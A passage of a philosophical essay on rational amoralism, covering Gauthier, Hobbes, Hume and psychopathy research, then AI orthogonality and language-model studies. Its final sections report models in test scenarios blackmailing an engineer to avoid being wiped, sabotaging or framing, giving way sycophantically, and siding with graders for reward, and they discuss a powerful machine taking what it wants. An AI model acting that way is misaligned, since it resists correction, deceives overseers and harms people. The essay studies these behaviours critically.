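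The argument also requires people to be unable to change their minds later. Zenzinger, drawing on Richmond Campbell, imagines someone who becomes a constrained maximiser, waits for her partner to commit himself, and then changes back because she still prefers 5 to 3. Her partner can foresee this, so he won't cooperate. Zenzinger thinks Gauthier has to argue that it is rational to give up the ability to change, which Gauthier never explicitly does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* raises the same doubt about whether transparent players would carry out their visible intentions when they would gain by ignoring them.

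Even if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it may not be rational to act on it. A shopkeeper might be safer if gangsters believed he would burn down his own shop rather than pay them, and the surest way to convince them might be to become someone who would. If they come for the money anyway, it is still irrational for him to burn down the shop. Gauthier needs to explain why it is any more rational for a selfish person to keep a promise to a stranger who has already done his part.

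Franssen (1994) also objects, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single person joining a population of simple rule-followers who are not choosing rationally themselves. The calculation above is limited in this way because it assumes that half the population is constrained and will stay that way. If everyone is deciding at the same time whether to be constrained, nobody has a fixed proportion to start from.

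Gauthier's idea may suit some machines better than it suits people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Danielson's approach, in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. If a program cooperates only with programs that would cooperate in return, the others can see this in its code, and its policy can't change if nobody can rewrite it. But if one program is written to copy its opponent's move and the other to do the opposite, they may keep reading each other's code forever without making a move.

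### When one side is much stronger

Vanderschraaf remarks that Plato's shepherd was only invisible, and that a blind assassin with keen hearing might still have killed him. Some agents, by contrast, could cheat in full view because nobody can punish them.

Hobbes had argued earlier in *Leviathan* that no one is strong enough to be safe without allies. One man may be stronger or cleverer than another, but the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Because of this rough equality, everyone needs allies, and it is dangerous for the Foole to lose them. The claim of equality was reasonable for individuals in the seventeenth century, but less so for an empire and a small island.

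Suppose the machine can get 4 by taking what it wants from its neighbours, whatever they do, and only 3 by cooperating. It then faces no dilemma, because it loses nothing if its neighbours refuse to deal with it. Hobbes's argument against rebellion is that nobody can reasonably expect an attempt to seize power to succeed, so it does not apply if the machine can expect to succeed. He also argues that a successful usurper teaches others to rebel in the same way, but this matters only if the others will ever be strong enough to try.

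Hobbes comes closest to facing this problem when he says that everyone must acknowledge others as equals. He argues that even if nature has made men unequal, they think themselves equal and will make peace only on equal terms, so the stronger man has to accept those terms. That is good advice for someone who needs peace. An agent that could win a war with little loss would have to weigh that loss against what it would give up by accepting equal terms, and might decide to fight.

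Hume accepted the consequence more openly. In the *Enquiry* he imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that strictly speaking we would owe them no justice and they could own no property, so they would depend on our kindness. If the machine were that much stronger than us, we would depend on its kindness in the same way, but its makers did not build it to be kind.

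Gauthier's constrained maximiser does no better here. He keeps his agreements because he gains more by cooperating than by not cooperating, so he has no reason to make an agreement with someone who has nothing to offer. The machine may have an excellent self-interested reason to leave the steel alone if the owner supplies its electricity. It has no such reason if the owner is an elderly man who can neither help it nor hurt it, though most people would think it worse to steal from him.

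## What the study of psychopaths shows

Clinicians describe real people who seem much like the fictional Hume's sensible knave and Williams's cruel husband. A psychopath may lie, steal and injure people without apparent guilt, and then correctly explain that what he did was wrong. Philosophers have treated such people as the closest real examples of an amoralist. If psychopaths reason as well as anyone else and still see no reason to spare their victims, moral rationalists have to explain what mistake they are making. Motivational internalism is false if psychopaths sincerely judge an act wrong but have no motivation to avoid it.

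### Who counts as a psychopath

The psychologist James Blair's *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* lists callousness, little capacity for remorse, superficial charm, a tendency to boredom and poor control of behaviour as traits of psychopaths. Most studies of offenders identify psychopaths with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which grew out of work by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare in the late 1970s. An assessor interviews the person, reads his criminal and medical records, and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, for a maximum of 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30, though some European researchers use a lower one. One group of items covers personality and feeling, such as glibness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse. Another covers an impulsive and antisocial way of life, including bad behaviour in childhood and living off other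 people.

A man can reach the cutoff of 30 on Hare's checklist with full marks on 15 items, so he can qualify while scoring zero for lack of empathy. Two men who qualify this way may have only ten items in common. Some items also count past offences, so the score partly measures the conduct that philosophers hope to use it to explain. For students and other volunteers, researchers mostly use self-rating questionnaires. These pick out people who are somewhat callous or reckless, few of whom would reach 30 on the checklist.

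### Nichols's argument and the rationalists' replies

The American philosopher Shaun Nichols made psychopaths central to the debate with a 2002 paper, *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism*. He separated two claims rationalists make, a distinction Zarpentine also uses. The conceptual claim is that a moral requirement, by definition, gives everyone a reason to comply. The substantive claim is that reason in fact requires people to be moral, so an amoral person must be reasoning badly.

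Nichols tested the conceptual claim by describing a psychopath to a group of students. The man has killed people for their money, and says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Most of the students thought he really understood that it was wrong, which is some evidence against the claim because it suggests that ordinary speakers can make sense of an amoralist. But Nichols asked what the man understood, not whether he had a reason to stop, so the answers count more against internalism than against the claim about reasons.

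His argument against the substantive claim is stronger. If psychopaths are irrational, they should lack some rational ability. They don't lack intelligence, and they don't seem to lack the ability to take another person's point of view, since a swindler has to be good at that. Autistic children often find it hard to work out what other people are thinking, yet they can tell moral rules from mere conventions, and Nichols believed psychopaths could not. Psychopaths do lack a normal response to signs of distress, and he concluded that their trouble with morality comes from a defect of feeling.

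Zarpentine also argues against the substantive claim, and points out that anyone who rejects it but keeps the conceptual claim ends up close to Joyce's error theory. To save morality, Zarpentine suggests rejecting the conceptual claim as well.

In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (2006), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett replied that rationalists can accept all the evidence. She had argued in 2002 that the comparison with autism supports rationalism. Many autistic people have difficulty reading others' feelings but are scrupulous about treating them fairly, apparently because they want to act for reasons they can justify. Psychopaths lack this concern for reasons even in their own lives. They abandon plans on a whim and ruin their own prospects, so Kennett doubted that they properly grasp what it is to have an end.

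Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, also argues that psychopaths' practical reasoning is impaired, and that rationalists can therefore explain their moral failings as well as anyone else can. Hare describes a man who wanted beer for a party, found he had left his wallet at home, and battered the shopkeeper to avoid going back for it. In a 1987 experiment, Joseph Newman and colleagues had prisoners play a card game in which the chance of winning fell steadily until every card lost. Psychopaths played for longer than the other prisoners and lost more money. When psychopaths are pursuing a goal, they tend to miss information that is not central to it. Maibom suggests that a victim's welfare may be one of the things they miss.

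These findings make the typical psychopath a poor model for the sensible knave, who knows exactly when to stop. They give less support to rationalism. A rationalist has to show that indifference to other people *is* a failure of reason, and so far we have only learned that the two often occur in the same men. In Newman's game, psychopaths did as well as other prisoners when the experimenters made everyone wait five seconds before the next card. A pause before a robbery might give a man time to notice the camera, but it's hard to see why it should make him care about the shopkeeper. *On Rational Amoralists* makes the general objection that calling psychopaths irrational is either factually false or conceptually dubious.

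Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks rationalists would do better to reply that people need feelings to respond to rational norms at all. He draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on emotion and decision-making. Coates's claim is plausible for prudence, since someone who feels no dread of a bad outcome may not avoid it. But if rationalists count feelings as part of being rational, a follower of Hume may wonder how much the two views still differ.

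### Hitting and talking in class

Nichols's belief that psychopaths cannot tell moral rules from conventions came from an experiment Blair published in 1995, which used a task psychologists had designed for children. Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three think talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said. They treat the rule about hitting as independent of authority.

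Blair read stories about schoolchildren to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. In some, a child hit someone or pulled their hair. In others, a child talked in class or a boy came to school in a skirt. He asked how bad each act was, why it was bad, and whether it would be all right if the teacher permitted it. The other offenders mostly distinguished between the two kinds of act, as people usually do. The psychopaths tended to say that none of the acts, including talking in class, would be all right even with the teacher's permission.

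Blair had expected the psychopaths to make the opposite mistake and treat hitting as only a breach of the rules. He suggested that the men, who hoped for release, were trying to show respect for every rule and could not tell which ones they could safely relax. He may be right, but an anxious man who understood the difference between moral and conventional rules might also condemn everything to be safe.

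Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, redesigned the task so that nobody could do well by calling everything wrong. They tested 109 prisoners with widely varying psychopathy scores and told them how many of the listed acts belonged in each category. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well a prisoner sorted the acts, but IQ and some narrower groups of items on the checklist helped to explain performance. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

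This study tested ten times as many offenders as Blair had psychopaths and used a better format, so it deserves more weight. It takes away one of Nichols's main pieces of evidence, and also a reply open to internalists. As long as psychopaths seemed unable to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, an internalist could say that they never really made moral judgments, so their indifference was no evidence against internalism. Still, a prisoner could pass the new test just by knowing how most people would sort the acts, as an atheist can list the seven deadly sins. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers that asked some participants what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others on both questions.

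In Blair's experiment, the psychopaths mentioned the victim's pain less often than the other offenders did when explaining why an act was bad. On the conditional reading, this is roughly what one would expect of people who had learned the sentence "you ought not to hit" without sharing the end it depends on. This evidence is thin, since it comes from ten men, and an error theorist could explain it just as easily.

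### Trolleys, lifeboats and questionnaires

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), tested judgment in harder cases. The participants were 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, and 35 men with no convictions. Each man answered yes or no to 21 dilemmas of the form "Would you do this?" In seven, the harm was impersonal, as when someone flips a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other 14, it was personal, as when someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. In a separate test, the psychopaths, unlike the other two groups, had shown no significant rise in the hormone cortisol under stress.

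All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm, and they did not differ significantly on either kind. The psychopaths also gave ordinary answers when asked directly how important it is to keep promises or not to steal. Cima and colleagues inferred that such judgments don't require normal emotion, and that psychopaths have moral knowledge but do not care about it.

The first half of that conclusion goes a little beyond the data, because a study with 14 psychopaths could easily miss a moderate difference. The psychopaths' average approval was higher than the other groups' in 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, though answers varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant. The second half rests on the men's crimes and their flat response to stress, since the dilemmas did not measure how much anyone cared.

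Other studies have found differences. Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than others to accept impersonal harm for a greater good. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopaths judged accidental harms more permissible than other people did, perhaps because the victim's suffering made less impression on them. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found a difference in what people said they would do, but not in what they said was acceptable. If that is right, the wording of the question matters a good deal, yet Cima and colleagues asked what people would do and found no difference.

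Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016; printed 2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas, and others used questionnaires based on the work of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, in which participants judge which reasons matter most in a case such as a man stealing a drug to save his dying wife. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, although this difference was not quite significant. The table also includes a second, smaller analysis of questionnaires about which kinds of moral concern people find relevant.

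| What the task measured | Correlation with psychopathy | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to harm one to save several (studies giving a single total) | 0.26 | Yes |
| The same, impersonal harm | 0.09 | No |
| The same, personal harm | 0.06 | No |
| Preference for principled reasons, such as human rights | −0.22 | Yes |
| Preference for self-interested reasons | 0.11 | Yes |
| Concern about harm | −0.26 | Yes |
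| Concern about fairness | −0.17 | Yes |
| Concern about purity | −0.15 | Yes |
| Concern about authority | −0.14 | Yes |
| Concern about loyalty to one's group | −0.07 | No |

These effects are small, and Marshall and colleagues take them as evidence against any pronounced general deficit in moral understanding. There are two reasons for caution. Fewer than one in ten participants in the main analysis were offenders or psychiatric patients, so most of the evidence concerns mildly callous members of the public. The dilemmas are also a poor test of whether someone knows right from wrong. A person who would push the man off the footbridge counts as giving an unusual answer, but a utilitarian would call it correct.

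### Stating a rule and appreciating it

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, accepts that psychopaths can say which acts are wrong but doubts that they mean it. He and his collaborators tested prisoners with a method also used to detect hidden racial bias. A word such as "murder" appears briefly before something the participant has to respond to. In prisoners low in psychopathy, words for moral wrongs automatically triggered negative responses. In those high in psychopathy, the effect was much weaker or absent, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. The responses are hard to fake because they take less than a second.

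Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths use moral words "in inverted commas", without appreciating what they say. Internalists usually say the same of the amoralist, and now have some data to support it. However, the data show that psychopaths lack a certain automatic reaction, and internalists and externalists disagree about whether a moral judgment requires that reaction. A judge who has tried hundreds of murder cases may no longer flinch at the word, but nobody would infer that she no longer thinks murder is wrong.

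A similar ambiguity affects the argument that psychopaths aren't criminally responsible because their lack of emotion makes them insensitive to moral reasons. In *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, Finlay (2011) replies to the philosopher David Shoemaker's version of this argument. Finlay argues that its claims about psychopaths' emotions, judgments and insensitivity to reasons are each ambiguous, and that the argument either shifts between their meanings or conflicts with the evidence. For instance, someone might be insensitive to a reason because he doesn't recognise it, or because he recognises it but isn't moved by it.

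### Patients with frontal brain damage

In 2003 the philosopher and neuroscientist Adina Roskies proposed a different test of internalism. Her examples were people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower front of the brain. One of them, known as EVR, was a successful accountant until he had surgery for a brain tumour in his mid-thirties. Afterwards he still scored well on intelligence tests and reasoned well about Kohlberg's dilemmas, but he lost his savings in a reckless business venture, couldn't keep a job, and went through two divorces.

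Roskies thought patients with this kind of brain damage were better evidence than psychopaths, because they had learned moral language normally and had once acted on it. They use the words as they did before, so it would be odd to say that they no longer understand them. Other people sweat slightly when they see emotionally charged pictures, but these patients don't. Roskies took this, along with the way they live, as a sign that their moral judgments no longer motivate them. If she is right, the link between moral judgment and motivation depends on part of the brain, and it isn't a necessary truth that moral judgments motivate.

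The inference from sweating to motivation is weak, since a person can be motivated to post a letter without any change in his skin. The patients also mostly mismanage their own lives, and seldom become violent or cruel. EVR seems to have had trouble carrying out sensible plans in general. He is therefore not a counterexample to an internalism which claims only that moral judgments motivate practically rational people.

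Kennett and Fine (2008), in *Internalism and the evidence from psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, defend internalism in another way. They think it concerns people's judgments about what they themselves ought to do in their current situation, not their verdicts on somebody else's imaginary dilemma. This is a fair point about the experiments, but it makes internalism much harder to test, because researchers can rarely be present when a patient decides, for example, whether to keep a promise.

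The patients' judgments may not be normal either. In a study that Cima and colleagues discuss, people with this damage were more willing than others to approve of personal harm for a greater good. Two people with similar damage from before the age of two grew up to lie and steal, and as adults they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. Feelings may therefore matter more for learning morality than for applying it. If so, a person who lost his moral motivation in middle age might keep his moral opinions, while a person who never had the motivation might not acquire quite the same opinions.

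### Larsen's doubts about the diagnosis

All this assumes that psychopaths are a distinct kind of person. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen (2025) disputes this and argues that courts and prisons have misused the diagnosis. *The Common Reader's Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (2026) quotes an essay in which he writes that experiments have refuted or failed to support virtually every claim about psychopathy. In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, an extract from the book, he reviews three decades of MRI studies and argues that scientists have used them to make the diagnosis look better founded than it is.

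The belief that psychopaths have no empathy illustrates the difficulty. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* describes a 2025 systematic review of this belief by Larsen and three colleagues. Psychopaths usually score as normal on questionnaires about their concern for others, though they may be lying or may not know themselves well. Their skin responses to other people's distress are weaker than average, but such responses measure alarm more than sympathy. In one brain-scanning study, psychopaths who watched a hand being slapped showed less activity than other people in regions associated with empathy. When the researchers told them to try to feel with the person, most of the difference disappeared.

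That study suggests that some psychopaths can respond to other people's pain but seldom do so unprompted. In terms of the factory and the river, such a man would give other people's harm a low but nonzero weight, which might vary with what he is attending to. Most people avoid thinking about suffering when it would be inconvenient to notice it, and he would be an extreme case of this.

Larsen's criticism shows that a high score is a poor guide to who is indifferent to others, not that nobody is. Researchers also often distinguish psychopaths with little anxiety, who tend to be cold and calculating, from those with a lot of it, who tend to be hot-tempered and may feel things strongly. An experiment that puts both in one group could find no average difference even if the cold ones judged very differently from everyone else. Larsen's argument therefore weakens the evidence that psychopaths make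 normal moral judgments as well as the evidence that they don't.

### What changes conduct

For years, most clinicians thought that treatment did psychopaths no good. *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research* (Larsen, 2019) traces the lasting influence of this belief. One source was a 1992 study in which Marnie Rice and colleagues examined a programme at a secure hospital in Ontario, where patients spent up to 80 hours a week in group therapy that they largely ran themselves. Of the psychopaths who went through the programme, 77 per cent later committed another violent offence, compared with 55 per cent of similar men who had gone to prison. Among offenders who weren't psychopaths, the programme seemed to help, as 22 per cent of those treated reoffended violently, compared with 39 per cent of those who had gone to prison.

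We can't learn much from this programme about the effect of calm moral argument, because staff gave some patients LSD and locked groups of them up together naked for days. It is therefore weak evidence that talking about feelings and responsibility only teaches a psychopath to manipulate people better.

The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin takes boys whom ordinary juvenile prisons have failed to control. The psychologist Michael Caldwell and his colleagues there thought that punishment had trapped many of these boys in a cycle, with each penalty making them more defiant and leading to another penalty. At Mendota, a boy's behaviour on one day determines his privileges on the next, so he can always start again and is soon rewarded if he does. The boys also have schooling and a lot of individual attention from clinical staff.

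In a 2006 study, Caldwell and colleagues followed 141 young offenders with high scores on the youth version of Hare's checklist. Fifty-six had been through the Mendota programme and 85 had received the usual treatment elsewhere. Over two years, the usual-treatment group were more than twice as likely as the Mendota group to commit violence in the community. The researchers did not assign boys to the groups at random, but they adjusted for known differences. Sinnott-Armstrong, who thinks well of the programme, says it reduces harm without curing psychopathy.

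The boys' behaviour at Mendota improved without anyone first having to convince them that violence was wrong. The staff began with what the boys already wanted, as someone who thinks all reasons are internal would advise. But daily privileges can't be the whole explanation, because the difference in violence lasted after the boys left and the privileges ended. The boys may have picked up habits of self-control, come to trust some adults, or found that they now had more to lose. They may even have begun to care about other people, as Tsai hopes the man who learns to knock will come to care about privacy. Arrest counts can't distinguish these possibilities, and the programme changed too many things at once to show which mattered.

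### What a real amoralist would have to be like

A single person who sincerely judged an act wrong but had no motivation at all against it would refute internalism, however the average psychopath behaves. To be a problem for rationalists too, that person would have to reason soundly about everything else. None of these experiments measured sincere judgment, motivation and reasoning in the same person. They support the weaker claim that some people know what others count as wrong, give fairly ordinary answers about it, and care much less than most of us about the people they hurt. Externalists can explain such people easily, but internalists who require only *some* motivation can also accept them.

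Even if someone found a man with no moral motivation, an internalist could still deny that his moral judgments were sincere. More testing would help only if the two sides first agreed on a sign of sincerity other than motivation, such as whether he applies his judgments to himself or revises them when he learns new facts. But to choose a sign, they would have to decide what counts as a moral judgment, which is what they disagreed about in the first place.

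Psychopaths are also not clear examples of the egoist who never feels wronged, who would be a problem for Gewirth's and Korsgaard's arguments. The American serial killer John Wayne Gacy, who murdered 33 young men and boys, complained that he was the real victim and had been cheated out of his childhood. He may have said this only for effect, but if he meant it, Korsgaard's argument about resentment applies to him.

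Studies of psychopaths are also limited as evidence about whether amorality is irrational, because of how researchers find their subjects. They look mostly in prisons and secure hospitals, and a criminal record contributes many of the points in their assessments. This makes them more likely to find callous people who plan badly than equally callous people who plan well. The good planners may never be arrested, and even if assessed, they would score lower because they have no record. So the poor practical reasoning that Kennett and Maibom point to may partly reflect who gets caught. These studies are least likely to include someone like Hume's careful knave, who is the most important case for a rationalist.

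## Whether AI systems can be moved by moral reasoning

Much of the argument about the dangers of advanced AI is about machines like the one in the factory, with one goal and no other concerns, though nobody has built one. It relies on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that an agent could combine nearly any level of intelligence with nearly any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and his examples include counting the grains of sand on an island and making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions, such as that a very unintelligent system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

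Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which makes his orthogonality thesis easier to defend than it sounds. Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be an excellent planner without being able to understand them. A Kantian could accept all this and still say that such a machine is not fully rational.

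The thesis is about what could exist and does not predict what people are likely to build. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy in practice. In 2012 he thought that simple goals, such as counting sand, would be easier to build in than anything like human values.

More intelligent machines may also behave better. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable current AI systems tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, which they attribute mostly to the effort companies put into safety training. Across nine studies with 3,895 participants, they found that people infer morality from intelligence itself. In two of the studies, participants rated an AI system, read that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent, and then rated it as more moral. That inference may often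 be right about today's products, but it would fail for an equally intelligent model that nobody had trained to behave well.

### Whether a clever machine would revise its goal

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object to the way people use the orthogonality thesis to argue that a superintelligent AI might destroy us. The usual argument is that such an AI would be beyond human control and could have any goal. They think this argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. To escape our control, the machine would need general intelligence like a human being's, which includes the ability to step back from a task, as when an adult playing chess with a small child realises that winning may not be the point. But the claim that any goal is possible seems true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal that somebody has supplied.

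Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who fear such machines expect the program to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would reason that far without also concluding that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a machine can consider whether another goal would be better, but will judge by its present goal, just as the agent dumping waste in the river would judge an offer to make it care about the people downstream. A machine that wants only paperclips will decide whether to care about ecosystems instead by working out which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep the goal it has. In Häggström's exception,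 a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine switches goals, and promises to maintain a mountain of them if it does. The first machine would then switch for the sake of the paperclips. Bostrom describes a gentler case, in which an agent resembling Gauthier's constrained maximiser makes keeping its commitments a final goal and lets others check this so that they will trade with it.

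This is convincing for a machine that judges everything by a single goal, but a real machine may not be like that. A biologist asked Häggström why the paperclip machine could not come to see that ecosystems matter more. He replied that if it did, its goal had never simply been to maximise paperclips. This reply makes the claim true by definition, and Finlay may have done the same when he said that a smoker who lights up no longer intends to quit. Müller and Cannon observe that people reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Someone might build a machine that does this too, and a thesis about what is possible cannot rule that out.

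### What selection might favour

A 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts that a highly intelligent machine that wants only paperclips is possible but denies that one is likely. It also accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality, and agrees with Yudkowsky that no argument would move every possible mind. It argues that if many machines compete, improve themselves and keep revising their picture of the world, one that values intelligence for its own sake should eventually beat one that wants paperclips. The paperclip machine has to work out what counts as a paperclip in each new picture and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, while its rival has to do neither. The essay offers humans as weak evidence, since evolution gave us an urge to explore the next valley and we ended up mapping the cosmic microwave background.

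The obvious reply is that the paperclip machine can also pursue intelligence as a means, for as long as it has rivals. The author answers that this doesn't settle which machine would survive repeatedly revising itself. That is fair, but keeping track of what a paperclip is may take very little computation compared with everything else the machine does. A single machine might also win early and prevent all further competition. The author regards this as the hardest objection and replies that even a machine without rivals would have to stay extremely clever to keep its position, but it could do that without giving up its goal of making paperclips.

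Companies, rather than open competition between machines, currently shape AI systems. They decide which models to develop and release, so the models that survive are the ones that suit them and their customers. Even if the argument is right, it does not help the owner of the steel. The author does not expect machines to come to love human beings, and a machine that wanted intelligence for its own sake could find plenty of uses for steel.

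### AI agents and psychopaths

Journalists like to call AI systems psychopaths, and Nerantzi (2025) examines the comparison in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*. She calls both psychopaths and AI systems "amoral calculators" because they lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but are good at finding means to their ends. The psychopaths she considers are "subclinical", cold and manipulative people who plan well and lead fairly normal lives. Her AI agents, as described in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, choose whatever action best achieves the goal they have been given. She stresses that psychopaths and AI systems lack moral emotions for different reasons. Psychopaths are sentient beings with impaired emotions, whereas there is not enough evidence that any AI system can feel anything.

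Nerantzi is mainly interested in responsibility, and the most useful part of her analysis is a test of consistency. Most writers deny that an AI system could be guilty of a crime, partly because it has no moral emotions and can't respond to moral reasons. She points out that anyone who argues this way should also hesitate to convict psychopaths, whom courts now hold responsible. Someone who thinks a psychopath is guilty because he can reason about what he is doing, meanwhile, can't excuse an AI system merely for being unfeeling. Other differences might still excuse it, such as its inability to suffer punishment.

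The comparison is a less reliable guide to how AI systems will behave. Nerantzi cites Blair's early finding that psychopaths cannot tell moral rules from conventions, which a larger and better-designed study did not support. The careful planners she has in mind are also the people researchers have studied least. She describes both kinds of agent as self-interested, which fits a swindler better than the factory machine. The machine would let its makers scrap it if that raised output. It has no wish for comfort or respect, so blame and daily privileges, which influence some callous people, would have no effect on it.

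Her account of emotion raises another difficulty. She follows Damasio in thinking that people need emotions to make decisions, yet she thinks AI agents choose effective means without any. If machines can plan without emotions, they might also be able to treat people decently without the emotions that people need for that. Experiments on machines are a better way to find out than analogies with human beings.

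### How a language model differs from the factory machine

A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. Its developers then train it to answer questions, carry out tasks and refuse some requests. It has learned from more moral argument than any philosopher could read, and nobody has written down one overall goal for it. Müller and Cannon list thoughts that the Go machine supposedly never has, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, but a language model can write an essay defending any of them.

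Such a model's ends are hard to identify because its conduct varies with the setting. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the Anthropic model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional stories that tempted it to do something seriously wrong. It gave in significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though the name has no bearing on whether the act is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it first learned from human writing, which includes much science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

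A language model might therefore have several ends that an argument could appeal to, or different ones from one conversation to the next. Whether moral reasoning can move such a model is three separate questions. Can the model produce moral arguments? Does an argument in conversation change what it does? Does training it on moral reasons change its conduct elsewhere?

### Producing a moral argument

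Language models can produce moral arguments. In one fictional scenario, a model whose stated purpose is to serve American interests learns from emails that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that decided to blackmail him often remarked that this was an ethical grey area, or that it could count as blackmail, before putting their purpose first. Kutasov and colleagues later removed nearly all such behaviour in Sonnet 4 by training it on thoughtful ethical advice. Sonnet 4 had written that advice itself, with the help of instructions and Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave. The model could therefore explain what was wrong with such conduct before it reliably avoided it.

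This looks like knowing right from wrong without caring much about it, which is how some researchers describe psychopaths. But it doesn't settle the dispute about internalism. An internalist can say that the remark about blackmail was not a sincere judgment, or that it came with some motivation, which the model's stated purpose outweighed. What a model writes may also be a poor guide to what produced its action. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

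### Responding to an argument in conversation

A prompt that contains no argument can still change what a model does. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model misbehaved more often when instructed to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. So to show that moral reasoning can move a model, we need to know whether good arguments change its answers more than bad ones do, not just whether its answers change after a moral argument.

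Suppose that a model wrongly calls an act permissible in 100 cases, and that it changes its verdict in 60 of them after a user gives a sound argument. Suppose that, in the same cases, it changes its verdict 55 times after an equally confident argument with a plain fallacy, and 50 times when the user merely insists that the model is mistaken. The soundness of the argument then accounts for only about 5 of the 60 changes, and most of the rest come from a tendency to give way rather than from a response to reasons.

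AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists it with deception among the common failures that developers try to train out of models. The training could easily go too far, because a model that never changed its verdict would avoid sycophancy but also ignore good arguments. Developers should want sound arguments to change a model's verdict much more often than fallacious ones do.

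A fair test of whether moral reasoning can move a model would include cases where the model's first verdict is right, since a good reasoner should then resist arguments against it. The test would also have to give the model a task to carry out, because a model might agree that it shouldn't read someone's private messages and then open them at the next step.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes models that had to choose between satisfying users and satisfying a grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. One wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Anyone who recorded only its choice would have counted it as loyal to users. Similarly, a model might accept a moral argument because it infers that the tester wants agreement.

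Even when a good argument works on an AI system, its effect may not last. A person persuaded to stop stealing can remember why the next day, but an ordinary conversation doesn't change the model itself, so unless the system stores notes, the argument won't carry over to the next user's conversation.

### Training on reasons

Training does change the model. Kutasov and colleagues tested Sonnet 4 in scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22 per cent of the time. They trained copies of it on different sets of examples and repeated the tests. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text.

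| What the added examples showed | Size of the set | How often the model then gave in |
|---|---|---|
| No added examples | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations, usually with more discussion of the ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of examples, in a larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

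The AI behaves well in every example in the first two sets, but the examples with more ethical discussion worked far better. The advice examples are the most interesting because the user has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Yet the trained model behaved better when it was acting on its own and was tempted itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Sonnet 4 had checked each answer against the constitution and rewritten it. When the researchers left out this step, the trained model still gave in to temptation 19 per cent of the time.

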